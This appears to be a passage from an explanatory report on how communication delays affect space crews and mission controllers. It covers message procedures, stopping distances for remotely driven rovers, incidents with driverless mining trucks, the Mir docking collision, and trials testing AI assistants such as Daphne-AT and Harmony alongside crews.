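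NASA's undersea missions show the same contrast between routine work and emergencies. Rader and colleagues report that one crew did more than 340 exploration tasks, spending half the mission with live communication and half with a 20-minute one-way delay and contact only twice a day. The two halves differed little in how many tasks the crew finished or how long each took. On a later mission, a 50-second delay did not prevent any normal activity, but communication broke down badly in simulated emergencies with delays of 5 and 10 minutes. A crew can put off a planned task until an answer arrives or do it without one, but can't count on either option in an emergency.

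Most of this research is about the crew, but *Mars Mission Communication Delays and Impact on Mission Controller Performance* (Diamond, Leon and de León, 2025) is about the controllers. It covers a 21-day simulated mission with a 20-minute one-way delay for part of the time.

| Controllers' results | Live contact | 20-minute one-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks left unfinished | none | 16.7% |
| Record forms with errors | 1 | 6 |
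| Workload score, routine tasks | 34.0 | 38.6 |
| Workload score, tasks with a problem | 52.8 | 58.7 |

With the delay, controllers left 12.5% of routine tasks and a third of problem tasks unfinished. The study was small, and the reported percentages would fit as few as 30 tasks, with three routine tasks and two problem tasks unfinished. The workload scores suggest that the delay was a modest burden compared with the problems, which added about 19 or 20 points while the delay added 5 or 6. Controllers' stress did not change significantly with the delay, but it rose when there was a problem. The crew couldn't tell, so a calm message from Earth doesn't mean that the controllers are coping.

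The 2024 review found no experiment on problem-solving at the longest Mars delay. All four papers on problem-solving at Mars-like delays used 5 minutes one way. The results summarised in the 2025 update don't fill that gap, though Diamond and colleagues come closest with a delay of 20 minutes. Nobody has yet published a test in which a crew and its controllers diagnose a complicated, dangerous fault with 44 minutes between question and answer.

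### Losing a common focus

*Collective Attention in Virtual Teams* (Carter, Lungeanu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that delay harms teamwork by disrupting collective attention, when several people focus on the same thing at the same time. A flight controller who notices an odd valve reading is much more useful if the crew are also thinking about that valve. With a long delay, the crew may have moved on to the pump by the time the controller's question arrives.

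*NASA-backed study reveals key to teamwork under pressure* (Tekip, 2026) describes a study in which volunteers in NASA's simulated spacecraft in Houston worked with people at Michigan State University who acted as mission control. Longer delays were associated with less collective attention, which was associated with worse performance. The decline was smaller in teams with more experience of the task. The researchers then used these results to set up a computer model, in which simple messages and shared leadership also helped to preserve attention.

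The evidence that experience helps came from people, while the evidence for simple messages and shared leadership came from the model and depends on its assumptions. Simple messages have no downside, so a crew might as well use them. Shared leadership needs more care in an emergency. It is sensible for the person who knows the cooling system to lead the discussion about it, but everyone must still know who has the authority to decide.

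Crews can also come to rely less on their controllers. People who had lived in the simulated spacecraft told Karasinski and colleagues in interviews that they relied more on one another during delays and welcomed the freedom from micromanagement. They ignored messages from mission control that were outdated or unrelated to their current task. Grace's 2023 thesis, *Investigating the Impact of Communication Delay on Mission Control*, reports a similar pattern in earlier studies. Controllers struggled to understand what the crew needed, their support became less reliable, and crews asked for it less. Ignoring outdated advice is usually reasonable, but a crew that gets used to ignoring messages may miss a warning.

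### Procedures for delayed messages

The best-tested remedy is a set of rules for writing and speaking messages. Kathleen Mosier and Ute Fischer developed it by studying which of their student crews coped well. The main rules, as San Francisco State University describes them, are:

1. Give each subject a label and repeat the label in every message about it.
2. Put everything the other side needs to know about that subject into one message.
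3. State when you are sending the message and the earliest time a reply could arrive.

Mosier and Fischer (2023), in *Meeting the Challenge of Transmission Delay*, tested the full set of rules on 24 three-person teams that worked remotely, by voice or text, on simulated life-support failures. Compared with untrained teams, those trained in the rules spread related facts across fewer messages and less often risked losing their shared understanding, but they misunderstood each other just as often. Labeling a message with its topic doesn't clarify ambiguous wording in the message itself.

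In simulated missions, trained crews rated their communication with mission control as highly on days with a delay as on days without one, while untrained crews rated it considerably lower on days with a delay. These ratings are the crews' own opinions, and the undersea recordings give some reason to distrust them. The laboratory result is firmer. Mosier and Fischer tested the rules together, so the separate effect of any one rule, such as using time stamps, is unknown. But time stamps take so little effort that planners needn't wait for that evidence before using them, and software can add them automatically. It would also be worth including the time of the newest data behind any advice.

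Text works better than voice for most purposes because people can reread it. Crews in the Houston trial liked being able to look back at recommendations without writing anything down. In an earlier laboratory experiment by Fischer and Mosier, summarised by Karasinski and colleagues, teams took longer to repair failures when there was a delay, mainly if they used voice. Teams without a delay may have made more incorrect repairs, perhaps because a quick answer left less time to think.

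Voice is still useful alongside text. A crew member with both hands inside a machine can listen but not type, and a controller can hear fear or exhaustion that a written report doesn't show. The undersea crews found that text and voice complemented each other, and they preferred text for anything that wasn't urgent. But somebody has to monitor both, and some controllers in Houston said that following two text windows as well as the voice channels increased their workload. A simple rule is to put every instruction in text and use voice only to draw attention to it or explain it.

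A shared display can remove the need for some messages. In the same trial, controllers who could see the crew's current step didn't have to ask about it, and crews and controllers together spent less time communicating, even when Frank and colleagues counted the texts. The delay affects the display too, so it should prominently show the time of the last update.

Read-back, in which the receiver repeats an instruction so that the sender can correct it, is harder to maintain across a delay. At the longest Mars delay, waiting for controllers to confirm a read-back adds 44 minutes. The wait is worthwhile before an irreversible step that isn't urgent, such as venting a tank. For more urgent steps, a second crew member can check the first one's reading against the text. This catches a misreading but not a mistake that controllers made when they wrote the instruction. None of the studies described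 here tested read-back separately.

Scheduled exchanges suit planned work. On the undersea missions, written daily reports replaced live conferences, and the crew got about as much done with contact twice a day as before. A schedule also helps both sides think about the same subject at the same time, for instance if they agree that the next exchange will be about the valve. But a fault report should never wait for a scheduled exchange. Given the emergency results, a schedule should not be judged by how well it works on a quiet day.

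### Braiding several conversations together

Braiding means holding several written conversations at once, in rotation, to use the time spent waiting for replies. While a question about a pump is on its way to Earth, the crew member answers one about a valve and then one about spare parts. Without braiding, two people with a 5-minute one-way delay complete only about five exchanges an hour and spend most of that time waiting.

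The number of conversations needed to keep someone busy is calculated the same way as fan-out. If messages take five minutes each way and each person takes two minutes to read and answer one, a crew member waits 12 minutes for each reply. That is enough time to answer messages in six other conversations, for a total of 12/2 + 1 = 7. At 22 minutes one way the total is 24, far more than anyone could keep track of, so people near Mars would have to run fewer and do other work while they wait.

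There is little evidence for braiding, and most of it comes from Braided Communications, which sells the tool. In one study, six experienced therapists took turns playing therapist and patient in one-hour typed sessions with a 5-minute one-way delay. The company concluded that therapy was feasible this way, but the study had no comparison group. The company also cites NASA research in which braiding made working communication more effective than current practice, and British research in which it made joint problem-solving faster without extra effort.

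Braiding can't make any single answer arrive sooner. It should help most when a crew has many independent questions, as when planning a repair, or when somebody needs company more than information. It is a poor choice for a procedure where each step depends on the last answer, and where mixing up two threads would also be more dangerous.

### What to send first

A crew reporting a fault has to balance speed against completeness. Every minute spent writing delays the answer by a minute, but leaving out a fact that controllers need can add a whole round trip to the wait. The crew can get most of both benefits by immediately sending a one-line alert, so that controllers can start gathering the right people, and then sending a full report within a few minutes.

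The full report should start with the crew's condition and the danger, in case the link drops partway through. Suppose the carbon dioxide reading in one module of a Mars ship begins to climb at night, with a 22-minute one-way delay. The report might read as follows, with invented readings:

| Part | Sample message |
|---|---|
| Label and times | CO2 MODULE 2, full report. Sent 03:46. Earliest reply 04:30. |
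| People | All four awake and well, no headaches. All in Module 1 since 03:43. |
| Problem | Module 2 CO2 rose from 2.4 to 4.0 mmHg between 03:00 and 03:40. Handheld meter read 3.9 at 03:42. Module 1 steady at 2.3. |
| Changes so far | Software raised Module 2 fan speed at 03:20. We have changed nothing else. |
| Not known | Whether air is actually flowing through the scrubber. |
| Next steps | Changing the fan filter at 03:55. If CO2 is above 4.0 at 04:15, we will switch to the backup scrubber without waiting for you. |
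| Request | Do last month's valve records show the scrubber failing? Useful until 06:00. |

The handheld reading saves controllers from asking whether the sensor is faulty. The crew's list of next steps lets controllers work out what state the ship will probably be in when their answer arrives. The crew request something that Earth can do better and that will still matter in an hour or two. Asking whether to change the filter would be useless, because the crew will have changed it before the report reaches Earth at 04:08.

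Controllers should answer under the same label, state the time of the newest data they used, and say what would make their advice invalid, such as the backup scrubber already running. Meanwhile, the crew should send a short update every 15 minutes, even if nothing has changed. The first update, sent at 04:01, reaches controllers at 04:23 and reports whether the new filter helped. If they have spent the 15 minutes between messages on the valve records, they can correct their answer before sending it, and the crew will have it at 04:45.

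## Protecting people near machines commanded from afar

Controllers who send bad advice about a valve can often correct it in their next message. But if they are driving a rover and an astronaut walks in front of it, their command to stop may arrive after the rover has hit the astronaut.

### Driving across a delay

People who can't see the result of a command straight away tend to stop and wait for it. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, tested people using a remote manipulator with a delay between their movements and the machine's. Most of them adopted the same method without being told to: they made a move, waited to see the result, and then made the next one. Ferrell could predict accurately how long a task would take with a delay from how people did it without one. A simplified version of the calculation is:

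time = time without delay + number of waits × (round-trip delay + reaction time)

Suppose a rover has to cover 100 metres at 0.5 metres a second, and its remote driver stops it every 5 metres to look. The driving alone takes 200 seconds. With a 6-second round-trip delay and 1.5 seconds of reaction time, the 20 waits add 150 seconds. When Mars is furthest from Earth, the round-trip delay is 44 minutes, and the same 20 waits would add nearly 15 hours.

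Even the shortest possible signal delay between Earth and the Moon can slow remote work. *Quantifying Operational Constraints of Low-Latency Telerobotics for Planetary Surface Operations* (2017) reports that a simulated geological survey with a rover took two and a half times as long with a 2.6-second delay, about the time a signal takes to reach the Moon and return, as with a delay of 0.4 seconds or less.

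In 2023, NASA tested longer delays to find out whether someone on Earth could drive an open lunar rover 6 kilometres in 24 hours. *Lunar Terrain Vehicle (LTV) Remote Teleoperation Studies Under Four Lunar Communication Latencies* (Litaker, Beaton and colleagues, 2025) reports on two studies in a simulation of the Moon's south pole. The delays were probably round-trip, since Jalopnik's *The Next Lunar Rover Might Be Driven From 238,900 Miles Away* describes the 6 to 8 seconds in NASA's 2023 simulations that way.

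| Delay | Training | Extra help for the driver | How people drove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | about 30 minutes | none | all in much the same way |
| 4 s | about 30 minutes | none | three different strategies |
| 6 s and 8 s | about 3 hours at each delay | predicted path, finer hand control | more use of cruise control, often at 1–1.5 km/h |

At every delay, all the drivers got through all six types of terrain. With a delay, they drove more slowly, braked more often and reported a significantly higher workload, mainly because of mental demand, frustration and worries about their own performance. The studies can't show how much worse an 8-second delay is than a 4-second one, because drivers at the longer delays had more training and better tools.

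One of those tools was a predictive display, which calculated where the rover could go before its pictures arrived and drew the prediction as a circle on the navigation screen. A display like this reduces the need to stop and wait, but it predicts only the rover's movement. It can't show an astronaut who stepped out from behind a boulder after the latest picture left the Moon. The drivers still did over 95% of their navigation with a panning camera on the rover's mast, to check for boulders and craters.

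They also found the rover harder to control below 1 km/h than at around 3 km/h, so a driver may be tempted to speed up near people, where the rover needs to go slowly. The drivers estimated that a beginner would need 20 to 100 hours of training to manage some of the tasks and a year to master them all. Passengers need protection too, and should at least have a brake. Astronauts who rode in a remotely driven rover called it "scary, uncomfortable, and disconcerting", according to Jalopnik.

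### Giving the machine a whole task

Supervisory control avoids most of the waiting, because the operator sends only a goal, such as a place to reach or an object to pick up. In 2013, astronauts on the space station used this approach to direct K10, a NASA rover in California, as it laid out a mock radio antenna. In the later SUPVIS Justin experiment, astronauts directed a humanoid robot in Germany the same way.

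Astronauts can also control machines directly from orbit when the delay is short. In 2019 the astronaut Luca Parmitano steered a rover in the Netherlands and picked up rocks with its arm, feeling the forces through a joystick, with a round-trip delay of a little under a second. As Wang and colleagues point out, avoiding collisions and responding to contact both need immediate feedback, so at longer delays the machine has to handle them itself.

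Supervising a machine by commanding whole tasks is also less tiring. In *Science and Exploration of the Moon Enabled by Surface Telerobotics*, volunteers in a simulated lunar habitat supervised a rover that had its own driving safeguards, and reported a consistently low workload. But a supervisor with a low workload may take on other jobs or machines, and may not be looking when somebody walks up to the rover. This makes it even more important that the rover can protect people without its supervisor's help.

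### How far it travels before it stops

When an astronaut steps into a rover's path, the picture takes one one-way delay to reach the operator. The operator reacts, and the stop command takes another one-way delay to reach the rover. The rover keeps moving all this time and then needs some distance to brake:

distance = speed × (round-trip delay + reaction time) + speed² / (2 × braking)

At 2 metres a second, with a 6-second round-trip delay, 1.5 seconds of reaction time and braking at 1 metre per second squared, the distance is:

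2 × (6 + 1.5) + 2² / (2 × 1) = 15 + 2 = 17 metres

The delay accounts for 12 of the 17 metres, so better brakes would hardly help. The table gives the distance for the same rover when someone or something else triggers the stop.

| What triggers the stop | Round-trip delay | Reaction time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rover's own sensors | none | 0.5 s | 3 m |
| A person beside the rover | none | 1.5 s | 5 m |
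| An operator on Earth, rover on the Moon | 6 s | 1.5 s | 17 m |
| The same, at the longest forecast delay for Artemis | 24 s | 1.5 s | 53 m |
| An operator on Earth, rover on Mars at its furthest | 44 min | 1.5 s | 5.3 km |

These distances assume that the person stands still. The rover in the example takes 9.5 seconds to stop. Someone walking towards it at 1.5 metres a second covers 14 metres in that time, so the two would have to start 31 metres apart. The planner should also add the error in the rover's estimate of its own position and the reach of any arm or load.

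Ji, van den Boom and colleagues (2024) note that communication delays in remote driving can change with location, congestion and weather. A safe distance has to allow for the longest delay, because an accident can happen when the link is slow.

Braking is also weaker on the Moon. A wheel's grip depends on the weight pressing it down, and lunar gravity is a sixth of Earth's. Braking at 1 metre per second squared on level ground would need a friction coefficient of about 0.6, a high value for loose dust. Wang and colleagues cite experiments on aircraft flights that briefly reduced gravity. Wheels gripped the soil less and sank deeper than on the ground, even under the same load. If braking were half as strong, the rover would travel 19 metres before stopping instead of 17, and further on a downhill slope.

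A remote stop therefore can't be the main protection for anyone working near the machine. It also depends on the operator looking at the right screen and on the link working. It is still worth having for slower problems, such as a rover that has taken a wrong turn towards a site where a crew is due to start work in ten minutes.

### Driverless trucks and the people around them

Australian mines have one of the longest records of people working near large driverless machines. The trucks drive themselves along planned routes, while people in control rooms, some of them hundreds of kilometres away, assign the jobs. The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026) reports that 78 converted trucks at the Roy Hill mine have moved more than 500 million tonnes. Signal delay hardly matters at these distances. Incidents at these mines are useful mainly as evidence of how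 people and machines end up in the same place.

*Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, from Western Australia's workplace safety regulator, WorkSafe WA, describes a night-shift collision between a driverless truck and a water cart. A control room operator directed the truck to turn right at an intersection and loop round to an excavator. The intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground. The water cart was coming the other way, and its driver didn't know the truck was about to turn. The truck detected the cart but, at about 40 km/h, was going too fast to stop in time. The driver had minor injuries.

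The cart had a screen that could show the truck's path, but its driver was not fully aware of where the truck was going. Detection did not prevent the crash either. Assuming plausible figures, a truck at 40 km/h that takes a second to respond and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared still travels about 42 metres before stopping. The earliest failure was in the mine's process for changing roads, which allowed a new road to become active in the software before anyone had put up signs.

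WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) describes the second case. A trailer that provided wireless coverage failed, and two driverless trucks stopped because other vehicles nearby had dropped off the network. The system kept a protective bubble around each of those vehicles. The trucks were still connected, but staff thought they had lost their connection and sent two workers to drive them away by hand. As the workers walked up to the trucks, someone deactivated the last of the disconnected vehicles. Its bubble disappeared, and the trucks sounded their horns twice and resumed their last command. One worker got into a cab and took control. The other jumped clear as the second truck drove past.

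The workers did not look at the lights that showed which mode the trucks were in. WorkSafe WA adds that earlier communication faults may have made them less wary, that staff could override functions meant to be critical safety controls, and that the trucks could not detect someone about to climb aboard.

*Implications of an autonomous truck incident*, in Australia's Mining Monthly, describes a similar restart at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland. After communications failed, an excavator operator lowered the bucket to the ground and left the cab. As the operator was returning, communications resumed, and a driverless truck waiting to load reversed into the excavator. Nobody was hurt. Queensland's chief inspector of coal mines said the equipment had no defects.

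In both restarts, the trucks stopped safely when communications failed, then moved again as soon as the system's conditions for moving were met. Testing only whether the trucks stopped would not have revealed the danger. After a stop, a machine should stay still, even if the signal returns, until a person has confirmed that everyone is clear and deliberately released it. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), the Department of Mines and Petroleum's code for these machines, lists remote restarting by someone who can't properly judge the scene among the risks to consider. It also treats a machine that starts without an "all clear" as a reportable incident, but not one that fails to start.

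These cases don't show that driverless trucks are more dangerous than ordinary ones, because the reports give no injury rates and people also die in collisions with trucks that have drivers. Resources Safety & Health Queensland's *Fatal accident involving light vehicle at coal mine* (2026) describes a collision in July 2026 that killed a passenger in a light vehicle but did not injure the haul truck's driver. Taking the driver out of the truck protects the driver but doesn't by itself protect the people outside.

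### Protection at the site

The best protection is to keep people and moving machines apart. An exclusion zone does this by barring people from an area while the machine can move. In its latest guidance, *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines* (2026), the state's Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety requires all machines to stop before anyone enters, on foot, a restricted area where several machines work.

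Exclusion zones fail if people ignore them, or if the boundary on the map differs from the one on the ground. WorkSafe WA's *Health and Safety Bulletin No. 9* lists among the causes of traffic incidents at mines poor compliance with the rules for entering and parking in active areas, including those with driverless vehicles. A zone can also be too small if the planner considers only stopping distance. The Government of British Columbia's *Weekly incident report* (2026) describes a driverless truck whose tyre burst and threw debris about 150 metres towards a shovel. A rover's battery or pressurised tank could also injure someone well beyond the rover's stopping distance.

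Some jobs can't be done from outside the zone. Mines still need people in their excavators, and a lunar crew will have to load, unload and repair their rovers. The next protection is for the machine itself to detect people nearby. Under the 2026 guidance, mines should either adopt this protection or give reasons for leaving it out. In the systems the guidance describes, vehicles usually work out their positions by satellite or local wireless and share them by radio. Such a system can't detect a person who carries no transmitter. Cameras and laser scanners can, but dust and glare interfere with them, and at the Moon's south pole the Sun is always low and the shadows are long. A rover should slow down or stop when its sensors can't make out its surroundings. If it does so too often for no reason, people will be tempted to switch the detector off.

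Speed limits make the other protections work better. Halving the rover's speed to 1 metre a second cuts its 17 metres to 8 and weakens the blow if it hits someone. But a limit is safe only on the surface it was planned for. At BHP's Jimblebar mine in March 2019, two driverless trucks lost their grip after heavy rain and collided at only 14 and 27 km/h, according to *BHP blames heavy rains for autonomous trucks crash*. Nobody was working nearby. Fully Loaded reports that the regulator then stressed that verifying local conditions was critical, since the operators may be in Perth. For a rover, that could mean lowering the limit automatically when its wheels slip.

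Anyone who has to approach the machine also needs a stop control on site, either on the machine or carried by hand. The control can fail if the person can't reach it or press it through a thick glove, or if a handheld unit loses its radio link, so the machine should stop when it loses that link. Stopping can also be wrong, as one of the people interviewed by Smith and colleagues warned about aborts. For instance, a robot arm that stops with someone pinned under it needs a way to release them. But the mining incidents suggest that a more common mistake is treating a paused machine as safe to touch.

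To prevent that, WorkSafe WA recommended that mines define the states in which people may approach a truck and make those states recognisable in the field. For a lunar or Martian crew, an approach could go like this:

1. From outside the danger distance, a crew member suspends the machine with a local control. No command from Earth and no returning signal can cancel the suspension.
2. The crew member checks a light on the machine that shows only this state.
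3. At the machine, the crew member disconnects the drive power and takes away a key, so that nobody can reconnect it without them.
4. They release any stored energy, for example by lowering a raised arm, and try to start the machine to prove that it can't move.
5. When the work is done, the person with the key counts everyone clear and reconnects the power. Only then can the operator release the machine.

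The third and fourth steps follow the lock-out procedure that mines use for maintenance. The crew must be able to do the first step themselves, because asking controllers to suspend a machine on Mars could take 44 minutes. The 2026 guidance has drivers sound the horn twice and wait five seconds before moving forward. Nobody can hear a horn on the Moon, so the crew would need a flashing light and a tone in their helmets, with a longer wait because people move slowly in spacesuits.

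### The collision with Mir

An operator can lose control of a machine even when there is almost no signal delay. On 25 June 1997, Vasily Tsibliyev, the commander of the Russian space station Mir, was steering an uncrewed Progress cargo ship towards the station by remote control. Russia wanted to know whether crews could dock these ships by hand, which might let it drop an expensive automatic system.

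Tsibliyev steered the ship from inside Mir, watching a picture from its camera. The radar that normally measured distance and speed was off because engineers suspected that it had interfered with the picture during a failed attempt in March. He had to judge the distance from how large Mir looked on the screen, and the station was hard to make out against the clouds below. His crewmates, Aleksandr Lazutkin and Michael Foale, looked for the ship through the windows with a handheld rangefinder but did not see it until it was very close. Tsibliyev braked too late. The ship hit a solar panel and then punctured the hull of the Spektr module, which began to leak air. The crew disconnected the cables running through Spektr's hatch and sealed it off. This cut off much of Mir's electricity but saved the station, and nobody was hurt.

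The apparent size of a space station is a poor guide to a ship's approach speed from far away. If a ship approaches at 2 metres a second from 1,000 metres, the station looks only 2% bigger after ten seconds. From 100 metres, it looks 25% bigger after the same time, but by then there may be too little room to stop. Small thrusters also brake weakly. A ship closing at 3 metres a second that could slow by 0.05 metres per second squared would need a minute and 90 metres to stop, even if its pilot reacted instantly.

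Russian officials quickly blamed Tsibliyev, who had spent more than four months in orbit since his last training on the ground. But the test's planners had left him without measurements of speed and distance, the two he most needed, so the crew's safety depended on his judging them by eye. A safer plan would have set a maximum speed for each distance and required him to break off the approach if he could not measure both.

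Planners can also choose a path that avoids a collision even if nobody acts. Spacecraft visiting the International Space Station need permission to come within 200 metres of it. Until late in the approach, they follow paths that would carry them past the station if their engines failed.

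## Testing an AI assistant with its crew before relying on it

A crew can test an AI assistant on simulated faults long before anyone needs it in an emergency. This is far safer than the way Russia tested manual docking, which was on a station with three people inside.

The test has to show that the crew and the assistant together do better than the crew alone. An assistant that diagnoses faults well can still fail, for example if the crew would have found the same answer in a manual just as fast. The test also has to include faults that the assistant gets wrong. The assistant helps on average when:

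accuracy × right + (1 − accuracy) × wrong > alone

Accuracy is how often the assistant's advice is correct. "Right" and "wrong" are the shares of faults that the crew resolve when they get correct and incorrect advice, and "alone" is the share they resolve without the assistant. Solving for accuracy gives:

accuracy > (alone − wrong) / (right − wrong)

Suppose a crew resolve 70% of faults alone, 95% with correct advice and 30% with incorrect advice. The assistant then improves their overall results only if it is correct more than about 62% of the time. If it is correct 90% of the time, the crew resolve about 89% of faults. But if most of its mistakes concern the few faults that could kill the crew, the crew may be safer without it despite the better average, so planners should repeat the calculation for those faults alone. A trial in which the assistant is always correct can't measure how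 well the crew perform with incorrect advice.

### What to measure

Researchers usually use five measures:

| Measure | Usual method | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Correct resolution | Count the faults that people diagnose and fix | A lucky fix after a wrong diagnosis |
| Time | Time each fault from first sign to fix | Failed attempts, if the average leaves them out |
| Workload | NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire | Short peaks, because people answer afterwards |
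| Situation awareness | Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART), a questionnaire | People who are sure of a wrong answer |
| Trust | Jian's trust scale, a questionnaire | Whether people reject bad advice |

The three questionnaires record people's opinions of their own state. Someone who has accepted a wrong diagnosis may honestly report understanding the situation well. SART scores also rise when a task demands less attention, so an assistant can raise them by making the work easier, even if people learn nothing more about the ship. A better check is to pause the simulation and ask the crew what the carbon dioxide level is and which fans the software has changed.

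A crew should trust an AI assistant only as far as it is reliable. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of research on clinicians, describes an experiment that scored people on whether they accepted correct recommendations and rejected incorrect ones. Crew trials should do the same and report the two rates separately, because a crew who accept everything will appear to perform well as long as the assistant is right. In some of the studies in the review, clinicians relied on AI too much when its explanations were very reassuring or time was short, and a crew in an emergency could easily face both conditions.

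### Daphne-AT in the laboratory

Researchers have tested Daphne-AT, an assistant built at Texas A&M University, more thoroughly with crews than any other. It checks a spacecraft's life-support data for values outside their normal range. It compares the pattern with a database of known failures, suggests a cause and gives the repair procedure. For instance, if carbon dioxide rises while oxygen falls, it may suggest that the carbon dioxide removal unit has failed.

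*Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT* (Josan, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial with 12 people who had backgrounds in science or engineering and were about 25 years old on average. Using a virtual model of a NASA habitat, each person tried to resolve five anomalies in a session with the assistant and five in a session without it.

| Average result | With Daphne-AT | Without |
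|---|---|---|
| Anomalies resolved, out of 5 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Workload score | 45.5 | 66.0 |
| Situation awareness score | 5.2 | 4.4 |

People also worked faster with the assistant. The difference in situation awareness narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The later journal paper, *Virtual Assistant for Spacecraft Anomaly Resolution* (Josan, Dutta and colleagues, 2025), reports no significant change in the total situation awareness score, although two of its parts improved: how much attention the task demanded and how well people felt they understood it.

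Twelve people are enough to detect an effect this large. The reported p-value for anomalies resolved was 0.002. If it came from a standard paired t-test, which compares the same people under two conditions, the true average gain was probably between about 0.6 and 2.2 anomalies out of five. So the assistant very likely helped these people with these faults, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

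More than 70% of the participants considered Daphne-AT reliable and trustworthy, and they were right. Daniel Selva, who led the project, said in an interview for TWiT's *More AI in Space* (2025) that it nearly always gave the correct answer in these trials. The trials therefore could not show whether people would have noticed a mistake.

### Daphne-AT in a simulated spacecraft

The team then took Daphne-AT to HERA, the habitat in Houston where NASA runs its 45-day simulated missions. *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Selva, Josan and colleagues, 2022) describes the first mission, in late 2021. Each of the four crew members worked alone on six faults, three with the assistant and three without. The crew then worked together on six harder faults, again using the assistant for half of them.

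At that early stage, Selva and colleagues reported that all their results showed significant improvements. But Texas A&M Engineering reports that across the full set of missions, with eight crews of four, Daphne-AT did not significantly change how long people took to resolve anomalies. Josan (2024), in *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation*, counts only 16 people in four missions. Selva mentions two studies at HERA, so the eight crews probably took part in two sets of four missions.

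Selva offers several explanations. The laboratory participants were mostly students who had about two hours with the assistant. The HERA crews were engineers, pilots, nurses and other professionals, who had 45 days to learn both the assistant and the equipment. They may have become so good at handling these faults that the assistant had little to add.

The two groups also had different help when they worked without Daphne-AT. The students had a manual of about ten pages. The HERA crews had a one-page emergency chart, adapted from space station practice, that listed each failure's typical readings, cause and repair procedure. Daphne-AT's database linked the same things, and its developers had taken most of the contents from HERA's own procedures, so the chart gave the crews much of the same information as the software.

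The chart seems the most convincing explanation, but the trials can't confirm it because so much else changed between them, including the software. *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2022) reports that speech recognition became much worse in HERA, probably because of echoes, and that crews needed to talk to the assistant while their hands were full. The team dropped the conversational interface for those missions. An inexpensive test of the chart explanation would be to repeat the laboratory trial with the chart in place of the manual. If most of the assistant's advantage disappeared, the chart would be the likely reason.

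Selva now suspects that a chart is good enough for simple or familiar faults and that an assistant will help more with complex or unknown ones. That is plausible, but this version of Daphne-AT was poorly suited to testing it, because it could match only the failures in its database and couldn't use anything the crew told it, such as whether a filter looked clogged. Its developers have since worked on a version that asks the crew to make such checks.

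The HERA result also doesn't prove that the assistant made no difference. A crew that works as a group produces one result, so eight crews give eight results. If an assistant had no effect, six or more of the eight crews would still do better with it about 14% of the time by chance. So an assistant that gave most crews a modest benefit could easily fail to produce a statistically significant result.

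Individuals differed too. Selva told TWiT that a couple of commercial pilots were more reluctant to use the assistant, and that at least one of them was also the mission's commander and wanted to keep control. Planners can't predict how a particular commander will react from an average over many crews, which is a good reason to test the crew who will fly.

### When the assistant explains itself

In a separate experiment, reported in *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) divided 30 people into three groups, whose AI agent had high, medium or low accuracy. Everyone diagnosed faults in two sessions, one with explanations of the agent's recommendations and one without.

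People performed better with explanations, and reported more trust, situation awareness and confidence. The agent's accuracy affected their performance, workload and confidence, but did not significantly affect their trust. If that result holds for real crews, a trust questionnaire would do little to help planners detect an unreliable assistant.

With about ten people in each group, though, the experiment could have missed a real difference in trust. Selva told TWiT that in later studies his team saw trust rise and fall as Daphne got answers right or wrong. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, a study of physicians using conversational AI, also found greater trust in the more reliable system. So people probably notice unreliability, but their trust may fall too slowly or too little to protect them from the next mistake.

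The benefit of explanations may not carry over to experts either. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that clinicians did best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. *The impact of AI explanations on clinicians' trust* (2025), a study of 28 clinicians, found that more explanation did not always improve trust or diagnosis. Explanations can also contain errors. In *Imperfections of XAI* (2025), a study of 136 people, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues found that imperfect explanations changed how much people relied on the AI and how well they did with it.

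An astronaut dealing with an unfamiliar fault may be more like the students than like a clinician reading a familiar kind of image. Planners should therefore test the assistant's explanations as well as its advice, and look separately at the faults it got wrong. HospiMedica describes a promising safeguard in which people commit to a first diagnosis before they see the AI's. This takes about a minute, and a crew can skip it when a fault leaves no time.

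### Newer assistants and the crews' wishes

Several other trials had no comparison with a crew working alone. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes astronauts on the space station who managed a water-quality analyser with the help of planning and fault-management software. Together, the astronauts and the software achieved an 88% success rate. The trial took place under real conditions, but the figure doesn't show how much the software contributed.

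Harmony is a newer assistant built on a language model. Hilgers, Vanderdonckt and Vatavu (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction in Space*, tested it with seven people who spent two weeks at a simulated Mars base in Utah. The crew used Harmony once before the mission and three times during it, the last time outdoors in spacesuits. On the mission, they asked it about 15 situations, from treating a teammate's dislocated shoulder to making pancakes with dehydrated ingredients.

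The crew rated the quality of the assistant's answers at 3.72 out of 5 on average and their confidence in them at 66%. They were satisfied with the first answer 71% of the time. These are the users' own opinions, and people can't reliably judge advice on subjects they don't know. The crew repeatedly doubted the answers about water purification and medicine, where a wrong answer could do serious harm, except when the person asking had relevant expertise.

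Ratings fell over the mission for Harmony's usefulness and for the trustworthiness of its answers. Ratings for "trust" rose, but on that questionnaire trust means confidence that the system will keep personal data safe. The crew also got different questions each time, so harder questions might account for some of the changes.

Harmony used GPT-3.5, which is far behind the models of 2026, so its scores are weak evidence of how good a current assistant's answers would be. The team first built a version that ran on the onboard computer. During the mission they switched to one that gave faster and more relevant answers, but it needed an internet connection, so a Mars crew could not make the same switch.

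NASA is testing a medical assistant that avoids this problem, the Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant, named after the crew member who looks after the others' health. Udinmwen (2026), in *NASA and Red Hat are building an open source medical system*, reports that it is meant to work without any connection to Earth. NASA does not seem to have published a trial with crews. The most useful trial would compare a medical officer who has the assistant with one who has only the medical references already aboard, and would include cases that the assistant gets wrong.

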